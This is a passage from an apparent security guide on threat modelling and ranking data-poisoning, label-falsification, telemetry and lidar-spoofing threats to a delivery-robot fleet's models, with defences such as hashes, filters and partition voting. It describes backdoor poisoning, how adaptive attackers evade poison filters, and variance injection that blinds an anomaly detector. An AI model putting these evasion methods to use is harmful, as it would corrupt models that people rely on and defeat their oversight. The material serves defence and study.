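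Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show that an attacker can get false labels into training data without access to the labels. The attacker adds small traces of malicious patterns to harmless software so that antivirus products label it as malware. A majority vote among the products would not help much if the same pattern misled most of them.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing several companies' products to flag harmless files. According to Reuters, Kaspersky's own products wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had used the same technique against its rivals, which the company denied. Krebs on Security (2015) reported, from interviews with the head of Dr.Web, a competitor, that Kaspersky and Dr.Web had both experimented with ways to expose companies that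 blindly accepted their rivals' findings.

The false alarms are well documented, but who caused them is not, and the damage is hard to measure because antivirus products also raise false alarms without tampering. In a later case recorded by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers found many altered copies of one piece of ransomware on VirusTotal. Some of the copies could not run, but products still classified them as the same ransomware. This is good evidence that the data was contaminated, but it doesn't show that any classifier became worse.

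These cases show that sources can agree without confirming one another. If several companies copy one another's verdicts, ten matching labels may come from one mistake. The fleet's repair records have the same weakness if mechanics replace motors without testing them first.

### The fleet's motor-fault model

Comparing the three current meters can reveal a broken meter, or an attacker who has access to only one of them. It gives no protection against a compromised robot, because all three readings pass through the robot's computer. The attacker doesn't need to calculate H, because anyone who takes a robot apart can see that the third meter's reading should equal the sum of the other two.

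Suppose a robot has two motors, and a worn one draws 4 amps when it should draw 3. The other draws 2, for a total of 6 amps, but the compromised robot reports 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Over four hours, the motors use 24 amp-hours of charge, while the reports add up to 20. A meter in the charging dock could expose the difference, after an allowance for charging losses and the robot's other electronics. This works only if the dock sends its readings to the server over a separate connection, because the attacker can change any readings that pass through the robot.

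A single robot can also influence training out of proportion to its share of the telemetry. Each robot supplies 0.5% of the readings, but most of those readings come from healthy motors. If the fleet has ten genuine motor repairs in a month and false readings from one robot lead mechanics to replace two good motors, that robot accounts for 2 of the 12 fault examples, or about 17%. The threat model should therefore record how many fault examples each robot contributes, as well as how many readings.

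The fault model takes only numbers, so text planted in a log cannot affect it. The company can mark that threat as not applicable unless somebody proposes a language-model assistant to read the robots' error logs and advise the mechanics. The assistant would read text written by outsiders, because the robots log the names of nearby wireless networks, which any resident can choose, and customers report problems in their own words. Hiding the network names from the assistant would remove almost no useful information, since they have no bearing on why a motor overheats. The customers' reports are harder to remove, because a remark such as "it was making a grinding noise" may be the best clue the mechanic gets.

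## Ranking the threats

The delivery company has now listed threats to its web images, labels, telemetry and live sensor readings, and it can't work on all of them at once. To rank them, it has to compare threats as different as a false label and a laser aimed at a robot. Most methods give each threat two or three scores and combine them into one number. The scores are usually judgements based on little evidence, so the combined number is less precise than it looks.

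### What a ranking has to combine

The team needs to estimate the harm by working out what the robots would do wrong, how often, and who could get hurt. It also needs to judge how feasible the attack is for a specific attacker. Falsifying labels is easy for one of the contractor's 25 labellers but nearly impossible for the passer-by, so a rating for "false labels" is of little use unless the team specifies the attacker.

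How long the tampering would go unnoticed matters most for poisoning, which can affect one weekly model after another.

Recovery can also take more work than it does for ordinary software. Microsoft's *security bug bar sample*, a guide to rating flaws in ordinary programs, takes into account whether a malicious change survives a restart. A poisoned model does, and correcting the bad records doesn't fix it either, because its parameters already reflect them. Somebody has to retrain it or go back to an older version. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether the team could trace bad data to the moment they entered the dataset, quarantine them, and retrain the affected models. A company that can't do these things will have more difficulty recovering from the same attack.

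A rough formula for the loss from one successful attack is

loss = h · t + r

where h is the harm per week, t is the number of weeks until the company stops it, and r is the cost of recovery. If false labels cause £2,000 of damage a week for ten weeks and recovery costs £15,000, the loss is £35,000. If the company notices after one week, the loss is £17,000.

### Severity, occurrence and detection

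Failure mode and effects analysis, from which Mauri and Damiani borrowed their list of failures, has its own scoring method. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*.

The fleet's scores below are illustrative.

| Threat | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Main reasons |
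|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced web images | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 | Lapsed domains are cheap, and the list has no hashes |
| False labels | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 | Few people have access, but false labels pass every integrity check |
| False telemetry | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 | The robots stand unattended, and hardly anyone looks at the readings |
| Lidar spoofing | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 | The attacker can wait until someone is in the robot's path, but needs special equipment |
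| Altered stored files | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 | An intruder has to break in, and a hash exposes the change |

The occurrence score of 6 for replaced web images is based on the assumption that the company will soon download the list again. If it has no such plans, a score of 3 might be fairer, which would give 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 and move the threat from first place to third. The team should agree on which situation it is scoring before it debates the numbers.

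The method needs two adjustments for tampering. The company should define detection scores by time, so that 3 means "within a day", for example, and 8 means "after several months". It should also account for recovery, which has no score of its own. It could include recovery in severity, but it would then have to raise the severity score for replaced web images, since removing their effects could mean repeating the pretraining.

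### Feasibility in place of frequency

Attackers choose what to do, so occurrence is less natural to score for an attack than for a bearing that wears out at a fairly steady rate. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, says that attackers "don't roll dice" but take the path that needs the least effort. It therefore recommends rating what an attack requires of the attacker.

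ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses this approach. It defines attack feasibility as how easily someone could carry out the actions on an attack path. The team rates the impact of each threat, identifies the paths to it, rates the feasibility of each path, and combines impact and feasibility into a risk value. The standard covers mass-produced road vehicles, so the delivery company would only be borrowing the method.

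The usual way to rate feasibility is to add points for five factors. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) reproduces the standard's points.

| Factor | Points, from the easiest case to the hardest |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 week 0; 1 month 1; 6 months 4; 3 years 10; 10 years 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
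| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Applied to the fleet, again with illustrative judgements, the points might come out like this:

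| Threat and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, by a current labeller | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| False labels, by an outsider who has to get hired first | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Replaced web images, by the competitor | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| False telemetry, by someone who takes over a robot | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
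| Lidar spoofing, by the competitor | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | Low |
| Altered stored files, by an intruder | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |

The first two rows differ only in who the attacker is. The ratings also go out of date, even if the robots don't change. If someone started selling a ready-made lidar spoofer, the attack might take a month, ordinary skill and specialised equipment, for a total of 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, which would make its feasibility high.

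The standard recommends two other ways of rating feasibility, and Röttgermann and colleagues expect all three to give different results. One is based only on how close the attacker has to get. It would probably rate putting a sticker on a bollard as hard because the attacker has to be there in person, even though the passer-by needs only £20 and an afternoon.

Röttgermann and colleagues also tested whether companies could use an older scheme called HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time. They compared ratings for all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The two schemes agreed on 189 (74%) and differed by one level on the other 67. The method produced some of that agreement, because the researchers calculated the missing time score from the other four. They also point out that experts will disagree about the inputs, and that no points system can fix this.

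The impact rating also depends on whose costs the team counts. In the standard, financial impact means the cost to road users, whereas in HEAVENS it means the cost to the organisation. False telemetry that wrecked motors would cost the delivery company a lot and pedestrians nothing, so it could rank high under HEAVENS and low under the standard.

### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft rates the severity of flaws in words, such as Critical and Important. In their 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues rated targeted data poisoning, which aims to cause specific errors, as Critical, and indiscriminate poisoning, which spoils the whole dataset, as Important. They rated an adversarial input as Critical if it produced the answer the attacker wanted, and as Important if it produced some other wrong answer or only made the model less confident.

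Microsoft later tied severity to how people use the model. Under its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), poisoning counts as a vulnerability only if it has a demonstrable effect on the final model. For a backdoor, this would mean showing that it survives training and that particular inputs trigger it. Microsoft currently rates poisoning as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker.

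These rules work well for sorting reports of flaws that somebody has found, but they are less useful for a threat model, because the company can't demonstrate the effect of poisoning on a model it hasn't trained yet. If it ignored the need for a demonstration, it would rate replaced web images, false labels and altered stored files all as Critical, because the vision model's decisions affect everyone on the pavement. The company would then know to take all three seriously, but not which to address first.

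Microsoft's current ratings for adversarial inputs fit the fleet badly. An attack that lets the attacker steal another user's data or use that user's privileges is Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. If the attack only changes the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. Read literally, that rule would cover a sticker that sends a robot off a kerb. Marshall and colleagues' older guidance works better here because it classes any scenario that could physically harm users as a catastrophic risk.

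### Likelihood times impact

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) use a simpler formula in *STRIDE-AI: A Threat Modeling Framework for Generative AI Security Assessment*, which is a separate work from Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

R = L × I

A score of 20 or more is Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium, and 5 or less Low. A *risk matrix* is a grid of these scores, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

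An attack's likelihood score is 5 if automated tools exist and it takes minimal skill, and 1 if it needs significant resources and no public tools exist. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give weight poisoning, or tampering with a model's parameters, as an example of a 1. Since impact can't exceed 5, weight poisoning can score at most 1 × 5 = 5, which is Low, however catastrophic the result. The scale also doesn't account for access. The hostile labeller needs hardly any skill or equipment, but must have a job at the contractor.

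The two researchers tried the method on a chatbot that read customers' emails, running 50 hostile prompts three times each. Before they added defences, 80% of the attacks succeeded, and they scored the main threat at 4 × 5 = 20. Afterwards 15% succeeded, and they scored the remaining risk at 2 × 5 = 10. The success rate fell by more than four fifths, but the score only halved. The caption to their matrix reserves Critical for scores above 20, so the first score would rate as High.

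They accept that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and plan a study with several assessors. The test also covered only one chatbot, so it is weak evidence that the scale would rank a robot fleet's threats correctly.

### NIST's scores are for controls

Souppaya and Scarfone also suggest a simple scoring scheme for comparing controls rather than threats. Such a scheme can score each pairing of a control with an attack vector by multiplying a score for how well the control works against that vector by a total for its other qualities, which is higher if the control is cheap and causes little disruption.

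To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose an intruder logs in to the training store with a stolen password. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, might score 3 × 12 = 36. Patching, or installing software updates, would barely help and might score 1 × 11 = 11. Strong passwords wouldn't help much either, but they are cheap, so they might score 1 × 15 = 15 and outrank patching.

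Patching scored 11 against only one vector. It might score much better against another, such as a known flaw in the library that opens the fleet's image files, so the 11 doesn't make unpatched software a minor threat. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the attack would do. On the same scale, a hash check on stored files might score 3 × 14 = 42, while replacing every lidar with a better-protected model might score 2 × 6 = 12. If the company mistook these scores for a ranking of threats, it would put altered files far above lidar spoofing, which could injure someone.

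### The trouble with multiplying scores

Suppose an engineer hears that someone has stolen a robot and raises the occurrence score for false telemetry from 5 to 6. The product rises from 210 to 6 × 6 × 7 = 252, so false telemetry moves ahead of false labels in the order of work, even though nobody could prove that 6 is right and 5 is wrong.

More fundamentally, these scores are *ordinal*, meaning they put things in order but don't measure the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were. If the team had defined an occurrence score of 4 as once in 30 years and a 5 as once in 10 years, false telemetry would be three times as frequent as false labels, but the formula would treat it as only 25% more frequent. Relabelling the 5 as 12 to reflect this, and raising every higher level to keep the order, would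 give false telemetry a score of 6 × 12 × 7 = 504, more than twice the 224 for false labels.

The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in radiotherapy, makes this objection to a method that it uses itself. It adds that averaging several raters' scores isn't justified either, and that multiplication can give too much weight to middling scores. For example, a threat rated 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 would outrank lidar spoofing at 9 × 3 × 5 = 135, though it is less severe and no harder to detect. Many different threats also end up with the same product, because the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 give only 120 different results.

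Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and concludes that people should stop using risk matrices. One problem is risk inversion, in which the smaller risk gets the higher score. For example, suppose the company uses Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's bands and defines each likelihood level as spanning 20 percentage points of annual probability and each impact level as spanning £20,000.

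| | Probability | Loss | Score | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 21% | £41,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Medium | £8,610 |
| Threat B | 19% | £99,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Low | £18,810 |

Threat B has more than twice the expected loss but the lower rating.

The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a result by the risk analyst Cox that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking threats at random when the more likely threats are the less harmful ones. Tampering may often follow this pattern, since pranks with stickers are probably common and mild, while a planted backdoor would be rare and severe.

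*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) also quotes Cox's estimate that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. That figure overstates the practical problem because it counts ties as failures, and a tie may fairly describe two similar risks.

People's scoring habits add to the problem. The same post reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. With the bands above, 3 × 3 = 9 is Medium and 3 × 4 = 12 is High, so many ratings could depend on one uncertain choice between 3 and 4. Written definitions do not fully solve this, as the post cites research in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even when they had guidance on what the words meant.

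The criticism also applies to CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software flaws and the basis of another method in ISO/SAE 21434. Jones argues in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”* that multiplying and weighting its ordinal values compounds the errors. The institute has an interest in this argument because it promotes quantitative risk analysis, but the point about ordinal values still holds.

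### Ranges, floors, money and pairs

Scoring is still useful. It gets engineers, mechanics and security staff to explain their reasons to one another, and it can separate large threats from small ones. The company mainly has to avoid reading too much into small differences between scores.

A simple precaution is to use ranges. The table shows how the fleet's products change if every score could be one point higher or lower.

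| Threat | Product | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced web images | 336 | 210–504 |
| False labels | 224 | 126–360 |
| False telemetry | 210 | 120–336 |
| Lidar spoofing | 135 | 64–240 |
| Altered stored files | 42 | 12–96 |

Altered stored files score below web images, labels and telemetry even in the worst case, so the scores support treating them as less urgent. The scores for every other pair of threats overlap, so they don't support an order among those three.

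A *severity floor* deals with rare but serious threats. The company could decide that any threat with a severity of 9 or 10 gets a full review, whatever its product. The team would then not have to review three higher-scoring threats before lidar spoofing. But people may learn to give a 9 to anything they care about. Someone could reasonably argue that false labels also deserve a 9, because a robot that mistakes a kerb for pavement might roll in front of a cyclist. The rule needs a written definition of 9, such as "could plausibly cause a serious injury", and the team has to apply it to every threat.

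Krisper's alternative is to use real quantities. If F is the expected number of successful attacks per year, then

expected annual loss = F · (h · t + r)

If an attack using false labels succeeded once in 20 years, the earlier loss of £35,000 would average £1,750 a year. But the frequency might be between once in 100 years and once in five, which gives £350 to £7,000 a year. Suppose a lidar attack would cost £500,000, mostly because of an injury, and would succeed between once in 1,000 years and once in 50. Its expected loss would be £500 to £10,000 a year. The two ranges overlap from £500 to £7,000, so estimating the losses in pounds doesn't show which threat is worse.

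Real quantities still have the advantage that the company can check them. If it estimates that it would find false labels within ten weeks, and in an actual incident it takes 30, it knows which figure was wrong and by how much. It cannot check a detection score of 8 this way unless the score is defined in weeks. But an expected loss can make a rare injury look like a routine cost, so the severity floor is worth keeping alongside it.

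The team can also compare threats in pairs, without scoring them. For each pair, everyone says which threat they would rather remove. Five threats make ten pairs, but 40 make 780, so this works best for a shortlist. Sometimes the rankings are circular, with labels above web images, web images above telemetry, and telemetry above labels. This usually means people were judging by different criteria, such as injuries in one comparison and repair bills in another. Pairwise comparison can't show whether even the top threat is serious enough to spend money on.

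### Evidence for a likelihood when incidents are few

The company has probably never caught anyone poisoning its data, and that tells it less than it might think. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet. If n independent trials produce no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a year of 52 weekly retrainings with no poisoning, the upper limit is

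3 / 52 ≈ 5.8% per week

At that rate, the chance of at least one poisoned retraining in the next year would be about 95%. The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every attack. If it would notice only one in five, the limit rises to about 29% per week. The real rate may be far below these limits, but the company can't conclude that it is low from one clean year of its own.

Counting opportunities often gives better evidence. An engineer can find out how many people can write to the labels, how many domains on the image list are for sale today and at what price, and how many robots or signing keys have gone missing. Robot thefts give a rough idea of how often someone could get a signing key. These counts show how easily someone could attack, but not how many people want to. To assess motive, the team can look at related events, such as vandalism of robots, disputes between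 the contractor and its staff, or failed logins to the training store.

Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is possible under certain conditions, so they are much better evidence for a feasibility rating than for an occurrence score. A lidar attack that worked on a private road may never have been tried on a public one. The share of the data that an attacker controls is also a poor guide to ranking, because 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models trained on datasets of very different sizes.

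The company's own actions can also change likelihoods. If attackers prefer the easiest route, making labels harder to falsify may make the competitor more likely to try tampering with web images. After any major change, the team should review the likelihoods of related threats as well as the one it has just dealt with.

### Recording uncertainty

A single number in a spreadsheet doesn't show whether it came from good evidence or a guess. The record for false labels might instead look like this.

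| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and route | One current labeller marks a certain type of kerb as pavement |
| Severity | 7, but 9 if a robot could roll into traffic; the team disagrees |
| Occurrence | 4; the four raters gave 2, 4, 4 and 7 |
| Time unnoticed | 4 to 20 weeks |
| Recovery | One weekly retraining if staff can find the false labels; otherwise, relabelling every image that labeller handled |
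| Evidence | 25 people have access; no known incident; nobody has measured how many false labels the second check catches |
| What would change the scores | Labellers can choose their own images; the company changes contractor |
| Owner and date | Head of data; 7 October 2026 |

The individual scores are more informative than their average. If one rater gives a threat a 7 and the average is 4, the team should ask why before settling on the 4, because that rater may know that labellers can pick their own images from the queue. The team should also allow "unknown" as an answer, because a guessed 5 looks the same as a 5 based on ten years of records.

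When two threats have overlapping ranges, finding out a missing fact is usually more useful than debating the scores again. For example, replaced web images drop from first place to third if the company doesn't plan to download the list again, and the head of engineering can probably confirm whether it does in one email.

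## Choosing controls and checks that would reveal tampering

The ranking shows the delivery company which threats to address first, but not which controls to use. Each kind of tampering leaves evidence in a different place, and some leave almost none. The table pairs each ranked threat with a control that has a fair chance of revealing it.

| Threat | Control | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
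|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced web images | Hashes published with the image list | Any change since the compilers calculated the hash | A picture that was already bad when they listed it |
| False labels | Relabelling of some images by another firm | Labels on which the two firms disagree | A mistake that both firms make |
| False telemetry | A meter in the charging dock with its own connection | Reported currents that don't match the charge used | False temperatures, which don't affect the charge |
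| Lidar spoofing | Comparison with the camera | An object that only one sensor reports | An attack that misleads both sensors |
| Altered stored files | Hashes and a signed record of changes | Which file changed and when | A change by someone who can also rewrite the hashes and the record |

None of these would reliably expose a poisoned image with a correct label. To defend against such images, the company needs filters, scans of the finished model, or a training method that limits the damage from undetected poison.

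### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A hash check proves only that a file matches a reference. If the competitor had bought a domain before the compilers of the image list visited it, the compilers' hash would match the competitor's picture. Under the NSA guidance, compilers should publish a hash for every item and periodically download the items again, and users should discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

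Discarding every picture whose hash doesn't match can remove legitimate ones, because the hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses the file. The delivery company can avoid this loss by reusing the pictures it already holds, although somebody may have replaced some of them before the company first downloaded them.

The guidance recommends that the owner sign the original data and that whoever revises it later sign the revision. Each of the contractor's 25 labellers would then need their own key instead of a shared account. A signature would show who labelled a kerb "flat pavement", but not whether the label was correct.

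A *provenance ledger* is a signed record that people can add to but not delete from. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The guidance recommends such a ledger so that no single party can change data undetected. This works only if someone other than the ledger's administrator keeps a copy of the latest hash, because the administrator could otherwise rebuild the whole chain without anyone noticing.

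The ledger would be almost enough on its own to catch a fleet labeller who waits until after Thursday's check to change a label. The change would leave a dated entry, and the import program could reject any label with an entry later than its check. The guidance also advises owners to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to abandon the run and audit the whole database if verification fails.

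Content credentials do a similar job for media files. They are signed metadata that record a file's origin and edits, but according to the guidance, they can't show whether the content is true.

### Agreement between sources

Pages collected by a web crawler have no original version to hash, so the guidance suggests checking whether different sources agree. For example, a developer could accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This check would also discard genuine pictures that appear only once. As with antivirus verdicts, sites that copy one another don't count as independent confirmation.

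For labels, the company can pay a different firm to relabel a random 5% of the week's images, or 2,500. If a hostile labeller falsifies 25 labels, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

One disputed label looks like an ordinary mistake, so the company should count disagreements by labeller and by type of object. Over ten weeks, the sample would include about 12 of the 250 false labels, all from the same person and on the same type of kerb.

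The company could do better by sampling where false labels matter most. If only 400 images a week show an unusual type of kerb, relabelling all of them costs less than a sixth as much as the random sample and covers every false label on that type of kerb. A smaller random sample would still be useful for finding errors nobody thought to look for.

### Filters and the base-rate problem

A poison filter examines training records before the model learns from them. Most filters convert each image into features and look for outliers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists clustering, isolation forests and spectral signatures among the usual methods. The spectral signatures method searches for a direction in feature space along which a small group of records lies apart from the rest.

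Suppose 50 of the week's 50,000 images carry poison, and the company has a filter that catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. That sounds accurate, but it gives

- 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 correct alarms
- 0.01 × 49,950 = 499.5 false alarms

for a total of 547, of which only about 9% are right. In general, if p is the poisoned share, s the share of poison that the filter catches and f the share of clean records that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

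s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is much smaller than f, most alarms are false however good s is.

The number of alarms is also a poor sign of an attack. A clean week would produce about 500, and if the false alarms were independent, that number would typically vary by about 22. A clean week would then produce 547 or more alarms by chance roughly once a year.

The same filter is more useful for cleaning the data than for detecting tampering. If the company discards all 547 images without investigating them, it loses 1% of its clean data and leaves two or three poisoned images behind. The discarded clean images may be the unusual ones that are most important for training, such as kerbs in snow, so the company should check what kinds of image the filter removes.

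If a second check on the flagged images had the same error rates as the filter but made unrelated mistakes, it would keep about 45 of the correct alarms and 5 of the false ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. But two filters that use similar features will probably make the same mistakes, and people are not a reliable second check either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had been altered but still had correct labels.

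### Recent filters and attackers who know them

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), one of the strongest recent results, filters poisoned records out of collections of pictures paired with text. The researchers reason that a small number of poisoned records can change a model only by pushing it repeatedly in the same direction, so the records must have something in common. For example, the same phrase may accompany pictures that look nothing alike. TraceGuard measures six such patterns, ranks all the records on each, and removes those near the top of several rankings. Defenders can use it without knowing the attack or how much of the data is poisoned.

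Across 19 attack set-ups, the newer filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of those set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after filtering. The best of the older filters in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poisoned records and 23.0% of the clean ones.

At these average rates, the fleet's week would produce about 49 correct alarms and 2,700 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be correct. Even that estimate is optimistic, because when Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%, and the rate in the fleet example is 0.1%. The filter also removed 5–10% of the records from unpoisoned single-source collections and 20% from unpoisoned mixed-source ones.

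Removing most of the poisoned records may not stop an attack. In one set-up, the filter removed 91% of them, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. This is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share of the data. A company comparing filters should measure how often the attack succeeds after filtering, as well as how many poisoned records each filter removes.

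Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. In one attack, spreading the poison over two alternative phrasings reduced the share the filter removed from 100% to about 13%, and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, changing both pictures and wording hid 99% of the poison but cut the attack's success without any filter from 87% to 8%. This supports their reasoning, since the attacker had to give up most of the attack's power to hide the poison, but the first attack shows that this won't always happen.

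*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a defence for models that summarise text. With 10% of the training data poisoned, its filter caught 90.4% of the poison from ordinary attackers, but only 73.8% from attackers who spread their records evenly across different levels of influence on the model. A separate test of the finished models still identified every poisoned one. However, the average score was 8.1, fairly close to the threshold of 7.5, so an attacker who also targeted that test might get past it.

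### Trusted examples and scans of the finished model

Many defences compare suspect data with a set that the company believes to be clean. Han and colleagues report that some use 100 trusted examples, others 1,000, and one uses 20% of the training data. They also cite tests in which five such defences stopped working when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single bad image among 100 made one of them perform worse than random selection.

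The company therefore can't treat a random sample of its own images as trusted. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. A safer trusted set would be a few hundred photographs taken and labelled by its own staff, with access controls separate from those on the training store. The company could also keep these photographs out of training and use them to test each new model without relying on the contractor's labels.

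Han and colleagues use verified poison as well as verified clean images. Their program calculates how similar a suspect image is to each verified one and takes a weighted average:

score = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)

Here simⱼ is the suspect image's similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. If τ is 10 and the suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned image and 0.6 to one clean image, its score is about 0.95. The program learns from a separate dataset how to measure similarity, so it doesn't need many verified examples.

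On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger. It discarded less than 2% of the data, so more than 48% of what it removed was poison. It has not been tested against attackers who know the defence. The company would also need some confirmed poison first, so the method is better suited to cleaning up after an incident than to discovering one.

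Other checks examine the model's behaviour instead of its training data. The survey describes methods that blur, cover or add noise to an input and see whether the answer changes. The model's answer for an ordinary kerb may change as the picture gets worse, but if an orange sticker triggers a backdoor, the answer may stay at "pavement". These methods can catch a trigger only when someone presents it to the model, so they are most useful on live images.

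### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from poisoned training data without detecting it. They divide the training records into separate groups, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based only on that record's contents, so adding other records can't change its group.

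With 250 groups, each model would train on about 200 of the fleet's weekly images. An inserted record enters one group and can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If n₁ models choose the leading answer and n₂ the runner-up, the number of insertions that can't change the result is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 0 if the leading answer wins a tie and 1 if it loses. For a vote of 160 to 90, 34 insertions leave the leader ahead by 126 to 124. A 35th makes it 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number in the program's list, so the vote withstands 35 insertions if "kerb" comes before "pavement" on that list and 34 if it comes after.

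Altering a record counts as removing the old version and inserting a new one, which can affect two groups, so the same vote withstands 17 altered records. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the defence. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), they also cover backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

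The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only labels. Its models all share features learned from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided into groups.

| Training pictures | What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes that half the test pictures withstand |
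|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| German traffic signs | Pictures and labels | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Adding models doesn't always add protection. In the 250-model test on pictures and labels, the average model was right only 35% of the time, which is about 88 correct votes out of 250, so a vote as decisive as 160 to 90 would be unusual. Training took 0.58 minutes per model, or about two and a half hours for all 250 on one graphics processor, and developers can train the models in parallel. Running all 250 on every camera image would be a bigger problem for a robot than training them.

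The labels-only version suits the hostile labeller much better. Its 250 models share most of their computation, and 25 false labels a week would be well within the 124 that predictions for half the CIFAR-10 pictures withstood. But the fleet's 400 images of an unusual kerb would supply fewer than two labels per model, so the votes on that kerb would probably be close and the protection weakest where this labeller wants to attack. The guarantee also fails if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained weights, because they could all inherit the backdoor.

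The NSA guidance recommends combining several models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This protection depends on training the models on separate data, since three models trained on the same 50,000 images could all learn the same backdoor.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the learning method that needs the least data. That would leave limited room to improve the voting methods, and progress would depend mostly on models that learn from fewer examples.

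### Is gradual change drift, and abrupt change an attack?

The guidance's rule of thumb is that gradual change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably an attack. A strong counterexample was published long before 2025. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It learned these patterns from one week's traffic and raised an alarm the next week if traffic departed too far from them.

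Before flooding part of the network, the simulated attacker sent extra junk traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal and not raise an alarm. Without this preparation, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% when the junk raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week, and 50% when the attacker instead increased the traffic by only 5% from week to week over three weeks.

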